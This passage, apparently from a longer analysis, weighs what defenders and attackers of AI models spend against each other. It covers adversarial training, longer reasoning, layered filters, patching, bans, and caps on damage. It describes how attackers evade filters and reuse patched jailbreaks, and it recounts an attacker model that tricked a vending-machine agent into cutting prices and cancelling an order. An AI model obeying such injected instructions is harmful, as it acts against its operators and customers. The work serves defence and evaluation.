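Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary examples.

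This training also took little computation. On the spam task, gradient search succeeded about half the time when it used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation on each message. The defender did adversarial training once, using a hundred-thousandth of the original computation, or as much as the attack would use on ten messages. Afterward, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

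When both sides add computation, the attacker gains the advantage. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation needed for a 2% attack success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation doubles the computation the attacker needs, but every slope was below 1. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, doubling the defender's computation increases the attacker's by only 41%, and the defender must use four times as much to double it. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. No model trained against attack strings at the end of a message reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

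However, this comparison counts the attacker's computation for a single input. A defender trains the model once, while an attacker with a thousand different inputs has to run a thousand searches, unless one string works on all of them. Larger models also needed fewer rounds of training, and attacking them took more computation for a given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

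Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the computation needed to get attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training, and this is a smaller share of its total training computation. The result supports the hopeful part of the forecast, but the analysis covers only the defender's computation, and only for classifiers.

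More recent work has applied the idea to chatbots and agents. In *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), researchers trained an attacker and a defender together and cut attack success rates by up to 95%, with no noticeable loss of ability in chat or reasoning. OpenAI has since trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, with about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, and used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker model succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of its direct injections worked. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and also tested whether the model refused too much.

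But a model may resist the attacker it trained against better than others. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a different attacker, with only 4 billion parameters. Within ten tries, it broke 93.8% of test cases on GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% on GPT-5.6 Terra, two less robust models from the same family. Attackers trained with two earlier methods had scored zero on both, so a tester who relied on them would have thought the models secure. On GPT-5.6 Sol, which was too expensive for the researchers to train against, 2.9% of single tries worked. That is more than 50 times the rate for GPT-Red, although these injections were of a different kind, hidden in material that an agent reads.

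Adversarial training substantially raises the search cost for known attackers, and a large developer can easily afford it. The evidence that this increase holds for new attackers is much weaker.

### Longer reasoning

A developer can also use more computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer without training them on the attacks. When the rules were unambiguous, such as solving a sum while ignoring a marked passage, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero. In another test, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced.

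*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect on open models. The table compares these results with two less favourable ones, from altered images shown to a version of o1 and from Yin and colleagues' attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra. The first row gives the average number of tries people needed, and the other rows give one divided by the attack success rate.

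| Test | Tries per success, least reasoning | Tries per success, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People attacking o1-preview | 11.0 | 22.6 |
| Fixed injections into QwQ-32B, an open model | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Altered images, o1 with vision | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Trained attacker, GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Even the favourable results are modest. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning budget 160-fold, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, meant that an attacker needed only about 2.7 times as many attempts. The figures for o1-preview come from only 20 successful attacks per level, and the three middle levels hardly differed. The result for GPT-5.6 Terra is the most relevant to current models, because the attacker had learned from its successes and failures against that model. The attacker succeeded within ten tries in 48.4% of cases at low reasoning effort and 43.6% at high effort.

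Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule, so it does little when the rule is vague. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved resistance to 35 known jailbreaks. But an attacker model that could reword harmful requests soon found versions that broke no clear rule, however long the target reasoned. Wu and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from longer reasoning on harmful requests.

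For extra reasoning to help, the model also has to interpret the input correctly. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that altered images defeat long reasoning because the model misreads them from the start. One of their vision models gained little robustness from more reasoning until they trained its image-processing part on attacks, and much more afterward. Reasoning therefore seems to add to the protection that adversarial training provides rather than replace it.

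More reasoning can also help the attacker. Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it got stuck. They also tested an attack that made the model reason less, though a monitor could detect this. If attackers can read the reasoning, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to reveal a secret. Wu and colleagues found that R1-Qwen-14B kept injected material out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Such leaks matter less if the attacker only wants to change the final answer.

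Extra computation inside a model does not automatically protect it. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models resisted jailbreaks better when they answered from an earlier layer than when they used all their layers.

The defender also pays for reasoning on every request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, doubling the reasoning for everyone means paying for extra reasoning on 9,999 harmless requests to slow down one attacker. Some of that money is well spent, since reasoning improves ordinary answers too. A developer can reserve the longest reasoning for risky actions, such as sending money or deleting files.

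### When layers multiply search cost

Suppose a message must pass two filters, each of which lets through one attack in 1,000. If the filters fail independently and the attacker learns only that a message was blocked, an attack gets past both about once in a million tries. If the attacker can tell which filter blocked each message, they can work on one filter at a time. They then need about 1,000 tries to get past the first and another 1,000 to get past the second, as long as the message still passes the first filter while they change it.

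*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, gives formulas for both cases. Let *p* be the chance that one layer fails to stop an attack, and *n* the number of layers. A blind attacker needs about 1/*p*^*n* tries on average, while one who keeps what they have learned needs about *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The last row of the table uses the earlier formula for attacks that end on detection and assumes the defender detects one failed try in 100.

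| | Blind attacker | Attacker who knows which filter stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Average tries, two layers | 1,000,000 | about 2,000 |
| Cost at one cent per try | $10,000 | $20 |
| Average tries, three layers | 1,000,000,000 | about 3,000 |
| Chance of beating two layers before detection | 0.01% | 0.8% |

A blocked message should therefore get the same response whichever layer blocked it, with no score or explanation that shows how close it came to getting through. This also makes things harder for honest users, who can't tell what to change when their messages are blocked by mistake. It affects how we read security tests too, because AISI's testers could sometimes see the filters' scores, and a criminal who couldn't see them might need far longer.

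The multiplication also depends on the filters failing independently. If half the attacks that pass the first filter also pass the second, even a blind attacker needs only 2,000 tries. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that added filters helped against simple attacks but less against long, complex ones, which suggests that some attacks are hard for several layers to catch. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends separate checks on the request, the model's reasoning, its internal signals and its answer. Checks on different material should share fewer weaknesses than filters that read the same text.

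The security gained from extra layers also depends on how they are arranged. In the newest Constitutional Classifiers, an attack that passes the low-compute first check never reaches the full classifier, so the search effort needed to beat each one doesn't multiply.

When each layer can block a message by itself, false alarms accumulate. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, two layers block about 2% and ten block nearly 10%. Adding layers is still worthwhile against a blind attacker, because search cost grows exponentially with the number of layers while false alarms grow roughly in proportion to it. The defender gains much less from each added layer against an attacker who learns, because search cost then also grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

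### Many attackers against many layers

Attackers can also launch more attacks, and Lohn asks how many layers would offset this. Surprisingly few are needed against blind attackers. Ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time leave about a 0.1% chance that any of five attacks gets through. With five million attacks, 27 such layers keep the chance at or below that level.

Protection against attackers who learn depends on catching them before they break through every layer. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which stops 95% of tries. Each failed try has a 5% chance of being detected. When the defender detects an attacker, it removes them and repairs every broken layer. Lohn calculates that the chance of even one breach is less than 5%.

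This is far too optimistic, because the calculation assumes every attacker has average luck. The earlier formula gives an attacker a 51% chance of getting through each layer before being caught, and therefore about one chance in 22,000 of getting through all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, we should expect four or five to succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Each added layer still roughly halves an attacker's chances, so 22 layers would bring the chance of a breach below 5%. Doubling the detection rate with the original 15 layers would reduce it to about 1%. It is hard, however, to find 15 or 22 layers that fail independently and that employees will tolerate. Lohn notes that extra defences can slow systems down, annoy users and add expense.

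### Patching and reuse time

Patching doesn't change the cost of first finding a jailbreak, but it shortens the time an attacker can profit from it. Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,000 to find and earns $50 a day. If the company patches it after ten days, the attacker loses $500. If the patch takes 40 days, the attacker makes a $1,000 profit. But if a similar jailbreak costs only $58 to find, as on Grok 4.5, the attacker recovers the money in little more than a day. Patching is therefore less effective when search is cheap, because the defender has to respond much faster.

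How long a patch protects also depends on what the attacker has discovered. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the idea behind a patched prompt often still works in new wording. An attacker model can write that wording. Yin and colleagues trained one against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and it broke 82.3% of cases within ten tries. Without further training, it still broke 73.9% on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant. The average number of tries per success rose only from 1.6 to 2.2.

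Some repairs are more thorough. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The same class worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix for biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 is another example. Both fixes came with a new model, and an attacker could have used the weakness until then.

Defenders can shorten that period by searching for attacks first. In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker model that looks for prompt injections against its browser agent so that the company can patch them. OpenAI still expected to work on the problem for years. Broad patches can block harmless requests, as Anthropic's early safeguards for Fable 5 did.

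### Bans and identity checks

Bans and identity checks work best on models that are already hard to break. A ban forces an attacker to replace the account, and an identity check makes the replacement more expensive. In the earlier example, an attacker who succeeded once in 10,000 tries spent about $1,010 on $10 accounts. If identity checks raised the price of a usable account to $200, the same search would cost about $20,200, while an attacker who succeeded once in 100 tries would pay only about $400.

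These prices are invented, and the argument for bans relies mostly on calculations like this one rather than on field experiments. Bans also do nothing against someone who runs the model privately or plants an injection in a public web page without using an account.

False alarms are a serious problem because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million users are attackers, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users. If a company banned them all, more than nine in ten of the banned users would be honest. Asking flagged users to prove their identity does less harm, since honest users lose a few minutes instead of their accounts. The company could then reserve bans for repeated attempts.

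### Limits on the damage from one success

All these defences try to stop attacks from succeeding. Limiting what a deceived person or agent can do instead reduces *G*, the gain from each successful attack, and works even when nobody recognises the bad input. If the expected gain from each use of an attack falls below the cost of that use, the attack is unprofitable however little the search costs.

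In a test by OpenAI, GPT-Red practised its attack on a simulation and then used it on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The system allowed no price below 50 cents, but that limit was too low to protect expensive goods. A rule against selling below cost, enforced outside the model, would have removed most of the gain from the first two attacks but would not have prevented the cancellation.

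Human approval is a more flexible limit, but it takes time. If a check takes 30 seconds and labour costs $36 an hour, each approval costs 30 cents. If one action in 10,000 results from an attack, checking every action pays only when a successful attack would cost more than $3,000. Checking is therefore reasonable for large payments but wasteful for most emails. This calculation also assumes that the person catches every attack, which is unlikely if they approve hundreds of actions a day.

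The same limits protect people. A company can cap the payments that one employee may make alone and require a colleague's approval above the cap. If a fraudster has an independent 5% chance of deceiving each of them, the chance of deceiving both is 0.25%. But if the colleague trusts the first employee's judgement, the second approval adds almost no protection. Unlike a phishing filter, a cap works without distinguishing fraudulent emails from genuine ones, though it sometimes delays a legitimate payment.
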